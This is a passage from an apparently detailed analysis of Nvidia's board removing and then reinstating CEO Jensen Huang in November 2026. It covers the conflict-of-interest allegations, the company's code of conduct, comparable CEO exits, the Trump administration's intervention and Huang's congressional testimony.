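The case for removal starts with Huang's power over a direct report's pay and career. Julie Roginsky and Gretchen Carlson, who campaign against workplace harassment, argued in HR Brew's *Jensen Huang's reinstatement as CEO sounds alarm to employees* that there is "no such thing as a consensual relationship" when the imbalance of power is so vast. The directors could worry without accepting that claim, because no manager at Nvidia had the authority to protect a subordinate from its chief executive.

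The reported relationship also affected the board's own work, because the directors relied on Huang's opinion of his managers. If he was involved with one of them, the directors could no longer accept his opinion of the others without question, and any internal successor would have to come from this group.

Nvidia also had to apply its rules equally. Amy Diehl, a researcher on gender equity, told HR Brew after the reinstatement that leaders must follow the same rules as their employees. Another specialist asked what a human resources department could say to the next employee who reported an affair, or unfair treatment because of one. Tangermann (2026), in *You Know Jensen Huang’s Employee Who He Had an Inappropriate Relationship With?*, relayed a December report from Bloomberg that the executive was on leave. Huang had his job back by then. Tangermann suggested that Nvidia wanted to keep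 her away from the press, but gave no evidence, and she may have asked for the leave herself. Even so, only the junior of the two was away from work, and that kind of result makes employees doubt the rules.

The reported relationship with Alice Huang raised a different conflict of interest, because her company, Megaspeed, was an Nvidia customer. If Jensen Huang had not disclosed the relationship, the directors had had no reason to check whether he favoured Megaspeed, and they could no longer rely on Nvidia's earlier finding that Megaspeed had done nothing wrong.

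Huang's exposure to foreign intelligence was a reason to remove him even if he had given nothing away. *Nvidia CEO Senate hearing puts executive conduct risk in spotlight* (Wilson, 2026) reports that he was told at the hearing on 3 December that the matter was about national security and "your vulnerability as an American asset". An intelligence service that has found one way to get close to an executive may try again. A new chief executive would also be a target, but would not start with a secret that someone could use for blackmail. This argument weakened somewhat once the affair was public. Dismissal would have ended Huang's power over Nvidia's decisions, but he would still have known about its products.

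The directors' doubts about Huang's candour made all of these problems harder to manage. A board can work around a conflict of interest it knows about, for instance by giving the decisions to someone else, but it can't do that if the chief executive conceals the conflict. After Huang admitted the first affair, the China analyst Bill Bishop wrote that "there is rarely just one lie", as Basu reported. Bishop was guessing, but *Wired* later reported that Huang had lied to the board about Alice Huang. If the directors believed on 11 November that he had misled them, they had a reason to dismiss him whatever the investigators might find about spying or smuggled chips.

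### What Nvidia's code of conduct requires

NVIDIA's *Our Code*, published in 2023 with an opening letter from Huang, applies to every employee and director. Its conflict-of-interest rule covers personal relationships. The New York Times quoted almost the same wording in November 2026, in an article The Business Times also published as *Jensen Huang said to have had relationship with Nvidia executive* (2026), so Nvidia had apparently kept the rule.

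Employees must avoid situations that "might create a conflict" between their personal gain and their obligations to Nvidia. The code lists "investments or personal relationships" among the possible causes. Anyone with a conflict must immediately give up "any decision-making role in the matter", and anyone who might have one should ask the company's employment lawyers for guidance. Penalties range from extra training to dismissal.

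Huang could have followed this rule fairly easily with Megaspeed by leaving all decisions about that customer to someone else. Following it with a direct report would have been much harder, because he would have had to give up decisions about her pay, budget and promotion. Only the board could have made those decisions independently, so in practice he could not have complied without telling the directors.

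The code does not expressly forbid a relationship with a subordinate. Its ban on "unwanted sexual advances" covers harassment but not a relationship that both people want. It also does not define "personal gain", so a defender of Huang could argue that an affair brings none, although the code's mention of personal relationships would then make little sense. The code refers employees to a separate conflict of interest policy, which may be stricter. The code allows dismissal but does not require it, so HR Brew went too far in reporting that Huang's reinstatement violated the code.

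The code is clearer on candour. It requires employees to cooperate with internal and external investigations and provide "complete, accurate, and truthful information". If Huang misled the directors after they opened their investigation on 8 November, he very probably broke this rule. If he misled them earlier, in an informal conversation, the rule might not have applied, though "intellectual honesty" is one of the company's stated core values.

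The disagreement is about the penalty, since few people now dispute that Huang broke Nvidia's code of conduct in some way. On 24 November he told employees that he had violated some of it and made "some terrible mistakes", according to one person cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia's Huang said he violated code of conduct, source says* (2026). He could not plausibly have had secret permission, because any waiver needs written approval from the board's compliance committee, and Nvidia has to disclose waivers for executive officers as the law requires.

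### How other boards dealt with similar conduct

Boards of large companies have repeatedly removed chief executives over relationships. The rules and findings in the five cases below are as the companies announced them.

| Chief executive | Rule broken | Time taken | Exit terms | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Krzanich, Intel (June 2018) | Non-fraternisation policy for managers | He resigned soon after Intel learned of a past relationship with an employee | Intel announced no severance | Press reports that the relationship had ended years earlier |
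| Steve Easterbrook, McDonald's (November 2019) | Ban on relationships with direct or indirect reports | A few weeks | Dismissal without cause; he kept cash and shares later worth more than $105 million | Three more relationships with employees, according to McDonald's |
| Bernard Looney, BP (September 2023) | Duty to be open with the board about relationships with colleagues | 16 months from the first complaint | Up to £32.4 million forfeited | BP's board concluded that he had knowingly misled it |
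| Ashley Buchanan, Kohl's (May 2025) | Conflict of interest rules | Less than four months after he took office | Dismissal for cause; he lost his share awards and had to repay part of a signing bonus | Little, because Kohl's published its main findings at once |
| Laurent Freixe, Nestlé (September 2025) | Code of conduct, through an undisclosed relationship with a direct report | Several months; a first internal inquiry did not substantiate the complaint | Dismissal without severance | Nestlé's chairman brought forward his own departure |

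Krzanich, Easterbrook and Freixe lost their jobs over relationships with employees, which makes their cases relevant to the report of 11 November. Freixe's case is the closest, because the woman reported directly to him and he had not disclosed the relationship. Krzanich and Easterbrook had broken explicit rules at Intel and McDonald's. Nvidia's directors would have had to rely on the broader conflict-of-interest rule, which made it easier for Huang to argue his case.

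Buchanan's case most resembles the Megaspeed question. Kohl's found that he had directed business on unusually favourable terms to a supplier founded by someone with whom he had a personal relationship. He had also brought in the same person through a multimillion-dollar consulting contract. Megaspeed was Nvidia's customer, not its supplier, but the conflict of interest is the same. The evidence was much weaker at Nvidia, where nobody had shown that Megaspeed received special terms.

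Looney's case shows the danger of relying on a chief executive's word. When BP's directors received an anonymous complaint in May 2022, Looney told them about a small number of past relationships with colleagues. The directors found no breach of the company's code, accepted his assurances and kept him. After new allegations in 2023, he admitted he had not been fully transparent and resigned. Nvidia's directors similarly backed Huang on 8 November and had to reconsider three days later.

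McDonald's, by contrast, acted before it knew enough. Its directors dismissed Easterbrook over what they understood to be a single relationship, conducted by text and video. In July 2020 the company received a new tip and searched its servers. Its lawsuit alleged that the search found evidence of sexual relationships with three other employees, and that Easterbrook had approved a large share grant for one of them. He apologised and returned his severance in a settlement in December 2021. Shareholders sued the directors over the original terms, among other things, but in 2023 the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claims against them and treated the decision to fire him without cause as a business judgment. For Nvidia, the case was a good reason not to settle Huang's exit terms before the investigators had finished, but a weaker reason to leave him in charge until then.

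None of the five was a founder, and their companies found replacements more easily. McDonald's and Nestlé named permanent successors at once, while Intel and BP made their finance chiefs interim CEOs and later gave them the job permanently. The cases show that dismissal was a normal penalty for this kind of conduct, but not how much dismissing someone like Huang would harm a company.

### The case for keeping him

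Nvidia had nobody ready to take over. Jo-Ellen Pozner, a management professor at Santa Clara University, told Lin (*‘Stay, with less’*, 2026) that an internal promotion carried risks because investors, regulators and trading partners would want a credible leader and a steady company. An outsider would have had to learn to manage about 60 direct reports or reorganise the company during a crisis. Kress could look after the finances and keep existing plans moving, but that left open who would make the next large technical bet.

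Huang's defenders cared most about those bets. Nvidia commits to chip designs, manufacturing capacity and software years before they have to work together, so a bad decision in 2026 might not reduce revenue until the end of the decade. That makes Rasgon's remark about decisions made ten years earlier less reassuring than it may sound. Work on products already in development would probably have continued without Huang, and the board could have mistaken a few good years under a new chief executive for proof that it had chosen well.

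Nvidia also had people with deep technical knowledge. Ian Buck, the engineer behind CUDA, had been at the company since 2004 and ran its business with the largest data-centre customers. Shay Boloor, a strategist at Futurum Equities, called him the strongest long-term internal candidate, according to Cameron. But Buck had never run a company, and Huang's management structure had given him little chance to show that he could overrule other senior executives and be right. The directors could reasonably think he would make a good chief executive in three years and still not want to appoint him overnight.

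The unfinished investigation gave them another reason to hold back. The allegations about the subordinate and about Alice Huang all came from unnamed sources, and the New York Times had not seen the video that two of the sources described, according to the reprint in The Business Times. Wachtell had been at work for only a day. The board could act without a criminal finding, as IANS pointed out in *Nvidia board can remove Jensen Huang as CEO without criminal finding* (2026), but acting on incomplete evidence could still be unwise. In 2023, OpenAI's board had reversed its dismissal of Sam Altman within days.

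A mistake would also have been expensive for shareholders. Several Wall Street analysts told CNBC that removing Huang could cut Nvidia's share price by 20%, a loss of about $800 billion at the company's valuation on the night of the meeting. The damage might have spread to Nvidia's customers, some of which depended on its investments and financial guarantees. The economist Mohamed El-Erian warned of contagion across the AI industry, according to Basu. Nvidia's directors owed their duties to the company and its shareholders, not to the industry, but the interests of the two were hard to separate because Nvidia had invested so much in the firms that bought its chips.

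Dismissal was also the heaviest penalty available. If the relationship with the executive was consensual and had not affected her pay or anyone else's, the board could have punished Huang and protected her without putting the company at risk. On the morning of 11 November, before the second report, Jason Schloetzer, an accounting professor at Georgetown University, told Lin that he expected Huang to "stay, with less". The board could appoint a clear second-in-command, be more open about succession and change some of its members. These changes would have begun to fix Nvidia's dependence on Huang while he was still there to train a successor.

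### What research shows about founders, departures and misconduct

Companies run by their founders have done well on average. Fahlenbrach (2009), in *Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance*, studied large American public companies, 11% of which had a founder as chief executive. An investor who held equal amounts of every founder-led company from 1993 to 2002 would have beaten a benchmark by 8.3% a year, and by 4.4% after he adjusted for differences between the companies, their industries and their chief executives. The founders also spent more on research and development, as Huang did.

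But boards and investors have usually replaced weaker founders, or the founders' companies have failed, before they could enter the sample. The comparison therefore partly reflects the fact that good companies keep their founders. Fahlenbrach's adjustments can't fully remove this problem, because nobody can measure everything that makes a founder last. The study also doesn't show what happens when a board removes a successful founder.

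Sudden deaths provide better evidence on that question, because boards don't choose when they happen. *An Analysis of the Stock Price Reaction to Sudden Executive Deaths* (Johnson, Magee and colleagues, 1985) measured the abnormal return in 53 cases, meaning the part of a share's price change that the market's general movement does not explain. Share prices tended to rise after a founder's death and fall after another executive's. One explanation is that some founders had stayed too long and were powerful enough to stop their boards from replacing them. However, the sample is small and old, and probably few of those founders mattered as much to their companies as Huang did to Nvidia. A dismissal for misconduct may also make investors wonder what else is wrong at the company, while a sudden death tells them nothing about its honesty.

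Studies of misconduct measure the damage from the scandal itself. *The Consequences of Managerial Indiscretions* (Cline, Walkling and Yore, 2018) examined more than 300 accusations against executives over personal behaviour such as affairs, violence and dishonesty. The companies' shares fell by an average of about 1.6% when the accusation became public. Their operating margins later shrank, and some lost business partners. The companies were also more likely to face unrelated lawsuits and federal investigations, which supports the view that private dishonesty can be a sign of wider problems.

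*We Studied 38 Incidents of CEO Bad Behavior and Measured Their Consequences* (Larcker and Tayan, 2016) examines how boards responded to misconduct by chief executives between 2000 and 2015. The cases had attracted heavy press coverage and included lies about personal matters and affairs with subordinates and contractors. The chief executive lost the job in 58% of them.

The difference in performance between companies that dismissed their chief executives and those that kept them doesn't isolate the effect of dismissal. Boards are more likely to keep someone who is performing well or whose offence looks minor, and those companies would probably have done better anyway. The comparison also leaves out cases that never became public. The averages are therefore a limited guide to Nvidia, which was worth around $4 trillion and had never had another chief executive.

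### Whether a chief executive can be too valuable to dismiss

In its simplest form, the argument that Huang was indispensable is a comparison of expected losses. Suppose that removing him would cost shareholders $800 billion, and that the worst outcome of keeping him, such as severe penalties over export controls, would halve Nvidia's value and cost them $2 trillion. Removal would then have the smaller expected loss only if keeping him raised the probability of that outcome by more than 40 percentage points. Few directors would have put the added risk that high on the evidence available on 11 November.

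The calculation overstates the cost of removal, though. Huang was 63, and Nvidia would have to replace him eventually, so by dismissing him shareholders would lose his remaining years in the job and the chance of an orderly handover. The analysts' figure of 20% also came during a scandal that would have hurt the company whatever the board did. But the calculation also understates the harm of keeping him, because it includes only one disaster and omits smaller harms, such as the loss of employees who no longer trusted the rules.

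It also leaves out how the decision would affect later behaviour. If a board will not dismiss a chief executive who has no successor, a chief executive is safer if he or she doesn't train one. The lack of a successor protected Huang, whatever his motive. John Coffee believed that Huang had deliberately avoided creating a second-in-command. Pozner allowed that Huang might have wanted to prevent internal politics, but said the structure had suppressed possible successors and concentrated power in his hands.

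Critics therefore regard Nvidia's dependence on Huang as a failure of the board. Choosing and preparing a replacement is among a board's main jobs, and Pozner thought it "doubtful" that Nvidia's directors had taken succession planning very seriously. They had known for years that Huang was approaching an age at which many chief executives retire. Illness or an accident could also have forced them to replace him at any time, however valuable he was. If they could not replace him for misconduct, they would have been just as unable to do so then.

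This is a fair criticism of the directors' earlier work, but it did not make removing Huang on 11 November less damaging. Shareholders would have borne the losses from having no successor. The directors could not correct years of neglect in one evening, so they had to choose for the company as it was. The criticism is a better argument for appointing a real second-in-command and setting a deadline for a succession plan if Huang stayed.

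The law also limits the argument from Huang's value. Directors may tolerate an affair for the sake of the business, but they may not knowingly tolerate illegal exports for profit. Leo Strine, then a judge on the Delaware Court of Chancery, wrote in a 2011 case about the coal company Massey Energy that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers". If the investigators had found that Huang had knowingly helped to divert chips, the board could not have used his value to shareholders to justify keeping him in a position to continue.

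Without such a finding, the choice depended mainly on whether the directors could still believe Huang. A second-in-command and closer supervision would have reduced the risk of keeping an executive who had broken a rule and admitted it. These measures would have helped much less with one who was still hiding things, because Huang knew far more about the company than anyone who might supervise him. If he had lied to the board, as *Wired* reported, the case for at least suspending him was stronger than the case for leaving him in charge, even at a high cost to shareholders. If he had only been slow to volunteer embarrassing facts, Schloetzer's middle course was easier to defend.

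## Resignation, the search for a successor and reinstatement, 12 to 23 November

The directors accepted Jensen Huang's resignation, and Nvidia announced it on the morning of 12 November in a press release that gave no reason for his departure. The board thanked him for his "immeasurable contributions". Harvey Jones, its new chair, said the directors expected Nvidia's operations, customer commitments and product roadmap "to continue without interruption".

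### The terms of the resignation

News reports gave both 11 and 12 November as the date of the resignation. NVIDIA's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice the company filed with the SEC, confirms that the board accepted it on 11 November, "effective immediately", and made Jones chair the same day. Colette Kress signed the notice as interim chief executive.

The notice contains nothing about severance, a consulting agreement or Huang's share awards. SEC rules require a company to disclose any material new pay arrangement with its chief executive, so the directors probably had not agreed to one with him that night. Huang kept the shares he already owned, and any older awards may have had their own terms covering a departure. A company must also disclose when a director resigns because of a disagreement over its operations, policies or practices, and Nvidia reported no such disagreement.

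### How a resignation under threat differs from a dismissal

An executive who resigns gives up most of the arguments available against a dismissal, because resignation is legally the executive's own act rather than the board's. If the directors had dismissed Huang, he could have challenged their decision by arguing, for example, that the meeting had broken the bylaws or, if they had cited cause, that he had not done what they accused him of.

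Huang can still try to show that the company forced him out. But US courts do not usually treat a resignation as involuntary just because the alternative was a lawful dismissal, and Nvidia's directors were free to dismiss him without cause. A court would therefore probably regard his resignation as voluntary even if, as Semafor's sources said, someone told him to resign or risk being fired.

Many executives' contracts provide severance after a dismissal without cause, but nothing after a dismissal for cause or an ordinary resignation. Executives who agree to leave quietly therefore often ask for part of that severance. Nvidia has not disclosed any such agreement with Huang.

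The resignation also made it easier for the directors to change their minds. If they had dismissed Huang for breaking the code of conduct, they would have had to explain on 23 November why the breach no longer disqualified him. Their first announcement contained no finding against him, so they had nothing to withdraw. Jones gave up part of this advantage within a week, when he told investors about a breach of the company's standards and then told employees about a "lack of candor".

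### Kress as interim chief executive

Kress, who was 59, remained chief financial officer while she ran the company. Investors knew her well. Before joining Nvidia in 2013, she had spent nearly 25 years in finance at technology companies, including Cisco and Microsoft. She presented the quarterly results on 17 November, six days after taking over.

Companies often have one person serve briefly as both chief executive and chief financial officer, but this removes a check. US law requires the holder of each post to certify a public company's quarterly accounts, so Kress, who held both, had to provide both certifications. The arrangement was suitable for weeks rather than years, so the board needed to find a permanent chief executive fairly quickly.

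### The search for a successor

Nvidia announced that it would consider internal and external candidates but named none. The press drew up its own lists, and *Who could replace Huang as Nvidia CEO?* (2026), an AFP story in The New Indian Express, collected the names that came up most often.

Many saw Kress as the favourite among the insiders. The others included Ian Buck, who ran the data-centre business, and Bryan Catanzaro, vice president for applied deep learning research. Analysts had also suggested Huang's daughter Madison, a senior director of product marketing. His son Spencer was a director of product management in the robotics division. If the board had chosen either of them, it would have struggled to argue that the company was becoming less dependent on their father.

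The outsiders included Lisa Su, a relative of Huang's who ran Nvidia's rival AMD, and Tim Cook, who had stepped down as Apple's chief executive in August. Trump endorsed Cook on the day Nvidia announced the resignation, writing, "A Legend replaces a Legend!" Cook could have reassured investors, but at 66 he was three years older than Huang, so the board would soon have had to search again.

The press reported an approach to only one of these outsiders, Rene Haas, the chief executive of the British chip designer Arm. The Financial Times reported on 13 November that Nvidia's board had contacted him, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia approaches Arm CEO Haas as employees seek Huang's return, reports say* (2026). Haas had led Arm since 2022 and had earlier worked at Nvidia for about seven years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Eyes Arm CEO Rene Haas as Potential Successor to Jensen Huang*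 (2026). Nvidia uses Arm's technology in its processors and had tried to buy Arm before abandoning the deal in early 2022.

The board responded that it had not formally engaged any candidate, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Board Says It Has Not Formally Engaged Candidates After Haas Report* (2026). Nvidia also said the process was at an early stage, Free Press Journal's *Who Could Replace Jensen Huang At Nvidia?* (2026) reported. Neither statement contradicts the Financial Times, because a director could have telephoned Haas to ask if he was interested without formally engaging him. If the newspaper was right, the directors were trying to replace Huang within two days of his resignation and had not planned for him to be away only briefly.

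### The campaign to bring Huang back

Huang's allies started lobbying for his return within hours, according to a Financial Times report cited in *How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026). They included Uber co-founder Travis Kalanick, Goldman Sachs executive John Underwood, and the investors Gavin Baker and Brad Gerstner. The press called their operation a "war room".

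The most visible part of the campaign was an open letter that said Huang deserved due process, "not mob justice". It had more than 170,000 signatures by 17 November, according to *Jensen Huang says he 'would be honored' to return as CEO* (Gioino, 2026). About 8,800 signatories identified themselves as current Nvidia employees and 94,000 as shareholders, but nobody had verified these claims.

If all 8,800 really worked at Nvidia, about a fifth of its workforce of more than 40,000 signed the public letter in less than a week. But the letter did not show how many employees disagreed, and those who were glad to see Huang go had little reason to say so publicly while he might still return. It also did not show how much of the company the 94,000 shareholders owned. Votes are counted by share, so a few fund managers could outvote all of them.

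Some professional investors did speak for themselves. Gerstner, of Altimeter Capital, and Baker, of Atreides Management, wrote to the board asking it to keep all options open, including Huang's return. Their request was more modest than the petition's and would have let the directors continue their search.

There is less evidence about customers. Huang said that many customers had called for his return, but he did not name them. Elon Musk, whose company xAI buys Nvidia's chips, said he was signing the petition. Tim Sweeney, the chief executive of Epic Games, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, also supported it.

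Paul Graham, Y Combinator's founder, wrote on 20 November that everyone in tech thought the board had made a huge mistake, "Except the board. But they are not in tech" (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*). That last remark was unfair to several directors, including Jones, who had run a chip-design software company, and the board's three venture capitalists. But Graham was right that the board had few public defenders in Silicon Valley.

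### The offer and the refusal of 17 November

On the morning of 17 November, a few hours before Nvidia reported its results, Huang published his first statement since resigning. He wrote on X that if the directors decided his return was in the best interest of shareholders, employees, the company and America, he "would be honored to answer these calls". He admitted "serious mistakes" in his personal life, said he had created problems for the board, and promised to cooperate with its investigation.

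Huang left the decision to the directors, but his public availability made it harder for them to treat his departure as settled. Until then they could tell investors that he had chosen to leave, but now they would have to justify choosing anyone else over him.

That day the board also announced a new standing committee on national security and export controls, the security committee. Suzanne Nora Johnson chairs it, and its other members are Stephen Neal and John Dabiri. The committee has to meet at least quarterly and hire outside experts in law, national security and trade compliance. NVIDIA's existing national security and global trade compliance teams now had to report directly to the committee, and to Kress on day-to-day operations.

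This gave the directors a direct line to the employees who vet customers and shipments, so the board no longer had to rely on senior management for bad news. Nora Johnson was a sensible choice as chair because she had joined the board only in July 2026, after the Megaspeed sales and the first public warnings about them. But the other two directors responsible for fixing the system had helped to supervise the old one. Neal had chaired the nominating and governance committee, which had overseen export controls until then, and Dabiri had been a member.

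Jones answered Huang at the start of the earnings call that afternoon, saying that the board "does not intend to reinstate Jensen as CEO", according to The Business Times' *Jensen Huang says 'honoured' to return as CEO if asked* (2026). The day before, a source had told CNBC that the board was not considering Huang's return and was focusing on its investigation. Gioino reported that bettors on the prediction market Polymarket gave Huang a 40% chance of rejoining Nvidia by December 2027.

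### Trump's intervention

The Trump administration was divided at first. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said on 15 November that if Nvidia were a bank, "a lot of the executives would be removed". He also urged the company to consider outside candidates, according to *Jensen Huang says he'd be "honored" to return as Nvidia CEO* (Scribner, 2026). Over ten days, Trump went from endorsing Cook to demanding Huang's return.

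| Date | Nvidia's board | The Trump administration |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Announces the resignation and a search | Trump endorses Cook |
| 15 November | Continues its search | Bessent calls for a shake-up at Nvidia |
| 16 November | Is not considering Huang's return, according to CNBC's source | Trump says he "would not mind" it, but still praises Cook |
| 17 November | Creates the security committee and rules out reinstatement | Trump's public support for Huang does not change the board's position |
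| 20 November | Has not publicly changed its position | Trump says Huang should "make a big apology and go back" |
| 22 November | Reportedly settles on Huang's return | Trump publicly urges the board to reinstate him |
| 23 November | Announces a unanimous vote to reinstate him | Trump says he convinced the directors |

Trump returned from China at the end of that week and asked Vice President JD Vance to talk to Huang, according to a New York Times report relayed by Stanciuc. Vance and Huang spoke privately over the weekend in a 45-minute call that one of Huang's allies had set up. Trump said he had also discussed Huang with Xi Jinping, and that Xi had called Huang brilliant (Mollman, 2026, *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*). US intelligence believed that Xi's government had targeted Huang, so Xi's praise was no reason for the directors to be less concerned.

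Vance worked to get the board an assurance that the administration did not regard Huang as a national security threat, and a statement that he was not facing criminal charges. Only a few senior officials knew about the talks. Trump said he had first consulted Todd Blanche, the attorney general, and Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, because he did not want to recommend Huang and then see him indicted.

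Both assurances dealt with questions the directors could not answer themselves, because they did not have the intelligence memo and could not find out what prosecutors were planning. But the statement that Huang was not facing charges applied only to that weekend. It did not rule out charges if investigators later found new evidence, or protect Nvidia from penalties for export violations. Neither assurance addressed his relationship with a direct report or what he had told the board.

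A person familiar with the matter gave Bloomberg a fuller account, published in The Business Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia followed unprecedented intervention by Trump* (2026). The person said Trump and Vance had been briefed on the national security questions and had seen no evidence that Huang had done anything illegal or jeopardised national security. The person also said Trump thought working closely with Huang was the government's best chance of protecting national security. That reason for cooperating with Huang could be correct whether or not he had done anything wrong.

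The directors also had to consider that the assurances came from an administration that wanted Huang back. According to Madhani and Rugaber (2026), in *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*, Trump had staked economic growth on AI and worried about the falling stock market. He also objected to affairs being the reason Huang lost the company he had built. Trump's Nvidia holdings were worth between $12.5 million and $58 million at the end of 2025. The White House said that outside institutions managed his portfolio and that he could not influence it. The directors had good reason to ask what evidence supported the assurances, although none of this shows that the assurances were false.

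Trump also feared that a Chinese company would hire Huang, though this was never very likely. Since 2022, US rules have restricted what Americans may do to help produce advanced chips in China. Huang also owned about 3.6% of Nvidia, so working for a competitor would have put his own wealth at risk.

### The weekend of the decision

The directors agreed to bring Huang back on the afternoon of Sunday 22 November, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Raw Story's *Nvidia's own execs were kept in the dark* (2026). Semafor reported that Trump had phoned into a board meeting to argue for his return. Madhani and Rugaber reported that Vance, Bessent and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also helped persuade the directors. Bessent had been calling for a shake-up a week earlier.

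In a CNBC interview on Monday, Trump said the directors had done what his administration wanted, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* (2026). Asked whether Huang would have returned without him, he said only that his intervention had been "very important". Other evidence supports his main point, that the government influenced the board, although he had an interest in exaggerating his role. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) described a weekend of planning by officials who gave the company assurances, and the board acknowledged the government's input.

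Nvidia's managers were much less involved in the decision. Its top executives learned of the return only at the last minute, according to Raw Story, and Stanciuc wrote that Kress had no part in the talks. The board had a reason to exclude her, because she was a candidate for the job Huang wanted back, but she was also running the company. If the reports are accurate, the directors heard from the president and vice president of the United States but not from the executives who would work for Huang again.

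### What the board announced on 23 November

The board said in its statement that it had voted unanimously to reinstate Huang, with immediate effect, after discussions and meetings with him. It said the directors were now "satisfied with respect to Mr. Huang's candor and ability to lead NVIDIA". They were also confident that his return posed no national security risk because of input from "senior levels of the United States government".

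NVIDIA presented several safeguards together with the decision, although most of them already existed.

| Item in the statement | What already existed | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| Jones as chair | The board appointed him on 11 November | He would stay now that Huang was back |
| Investigating committee | The board announced it on 8 November, and the independent directors hired counsel on 10 November | A promise that the investigation would "proceed to conclusion" despite the reinstatement |
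| Huang's cooperation | He promised it on 8 November and repeated the promise on 17 November | Nothing |
| Security committee | The board announced it on 17 November, with outside experts | It was hiring lawyers with national security experience |
| Chief compliance officer | Department heads managed compliance in their own areas | A search for someone to oversee compliance across Nvidia |
| Candour | Jones had complained of a "lack of candor" on 18 November | The directors were satisfied |
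| National security risk | On 8 November the board had no reason to believe secrets had leaked | Confidence based on the government's input |

The main new safeguard was a chief compliance officer, who would report to the nominating and governance committee. That committee consists of independent directors, so Huang would not be the only person to hear about a problem. But on 23 November Nvidia was only starting to search for one, and it did not explain how the officer would work with the trade compliance team, which reported to the security committee.

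Jones's position mattered more immediately because Huang would no longer preside over discussions of his own conduct. Jones had served with Huang since 1993 and knew him well, but he had just publicly reversed his position.

The reinstatement also weakened one of the safeguards. On 17 November Nvidia had arranged for the national security and trade compliance teams to report to Kress, as interim chief executive, on day-to-day operations. If the arrangement applied to whoever was chief executive, the people checking Nvidia's exports now worked for Huang again. They could still go to the security committee, but some would have to decide whether to report matters that involved their own boss. The statement did not mention any change to this arrangement.

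The finding on candour is hard to assess. The directors could have meant that Huang had been truthful all along and they had misunderstood him, but they more probably meant that he had now told them what they needed to know. According to Gioino, Reuters had also reported a relationship with another Nvidia employee after his resignation. Neither Nvidia nor Huang had confirmed it, and the directors did not say whether they had asked him about it.

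The directors told shareholders that Huang's return posed no risk to national security, even though the committee they had created to examine the reported intelligence effort against him had not finished its work. They relied on the government instead. The committee could still reach a different conclusion, but it would then have to tell the directors that they had been wrong to reinstate him.

### What Nvidia did not disclose

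In the statement Nvidia left out much that shareholders would have needed to judge the decision:

- which officials had spoken to the board, and what evidence they had given it;
- what the investigators had found so far, or whether the directors had asked them before voting;
- whether Huang had broken the code of conduct, and whether he faced any penalty;
- his pay, and whether his resignation had cancelled any share awards that the board then restored;
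- who would supervise the executive who had reported to him, and whether he would stay out of decisions about Megaspeed;
- whether the board would now appoint a second-in-command or publish a succession plan.

Some of this information may have been classified or private, and lawyers would have advised against discussing evidence during an investigation. Neither reason explains why the directors said nothing about a penalty, a second-in-command or Megaspeed, since they could have addressed all three without revealing anything about the inquiry. The directors may have imposed conditions privately, but shareholders could not rely on conditions they did not know about.

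In the statement, Huang thanked the board, Kress, employees and shareholders and promised "the greatest humility". He did not apologise, although Trump had asked for a big apology three days earlier. By the next day, according to Stanciuc, Huang had told staff he was "terribly sorry".

### Why the directors changed their minds

The directors publicly attributed their change of mind to their talks with Huang and the government's assurances. Outsiders have suggested other causes. Scribner (2026), in *5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang*, listed Trump's pressure, the fall in the share price, the backlash in Silicon Valley, the difficulty of replacing a founder, and the chance of a compromise that kept the investigation going.

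The dates help to separate these causes, because the board was still refusing to reinstate Huang on 17 November and had given in by the 22nd. The petition already had more than 170,000 signatures when Jones ruled out reinstatement, and only a little over 180,000 when the board reversed itself. Public support for Huang may have made the reversal more comfortable, but it was not enough to cause it. The directors had also known from the start that there was no obvious successor. Their search may have taught them that the best outsiders were unwilling to come, but no report has shown this.

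The share price and the government's position did change during those five days. Nvidia's shares fell sharply in the week after the results. Trump told CNBC that the fall had helped him, and that the directors were much more open to persuasion on Sunday than about ten days earlier, according to Stanciuc. The fall gave the directors evidence of what Huang's absence might cost shareholders. It also cost Tench Coxe and Mark Stevens, who had large holdings, a great deal of money.

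The assurances probably mattered because they removed a reason not to reinstate Huang. A source told Madhani and Rugaber that the White House chose Vance, who had worked in Silicon Valley, to help the directors overcome their reservations. While the directors feared that prosecutors might charge Huang, reinstating him could have led to a second, worse crisis. Once the administration had told them that he was neither a security threat nor facing charges, they could blame its advice if something went wrong.

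The directors could not learn from the share price or the government whether Huang had been honest with them. Only their meetings with him could have changed their view of his honesty, and neither he nor the board has disclosed what he told them.

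## What Huang told Congress, and the inquiries still open

On 1 December, eight days after Nvidia's board reinstated him, Jensen Huang answered questions behind closed doors from the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the House Select Committee on China. Two days later he testified publicly before the Senate Banking Committee. He was under oath both times. The directors had not explained why they were now satisfied with his candour, so his testimony is the best public evidence of what he had and had not told them.

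### The interview and the hearing

The House session was a transcribed interview, meaning it was private and a stenographer recorded it in full. Only the committees' chairmen, their senior Democrats and some staff took part, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Jensen Huang faces Congress behind closed doors and under oath*. Brian Mast, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said Huang had agreed to this format. The House Intelligence Committee had planned to join but withdrew the day before. Its chairman, Eric Crawford, said it would handle the classified side and question Huang separately. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, responded, "I don't buy it," and said the public needed the information.

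The interview lasted 12 hours according to the Associated Press (*Nvidia's Jensen Huang wraps marathon 12-hour interview, but leaves lawmakers frustrated*, 2026), nearly 12 according to NPR (*Nvidia's Huang said 'I do not recall' 138 times*, 2026), and more than 11 according to Mollman and Feldman (*Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

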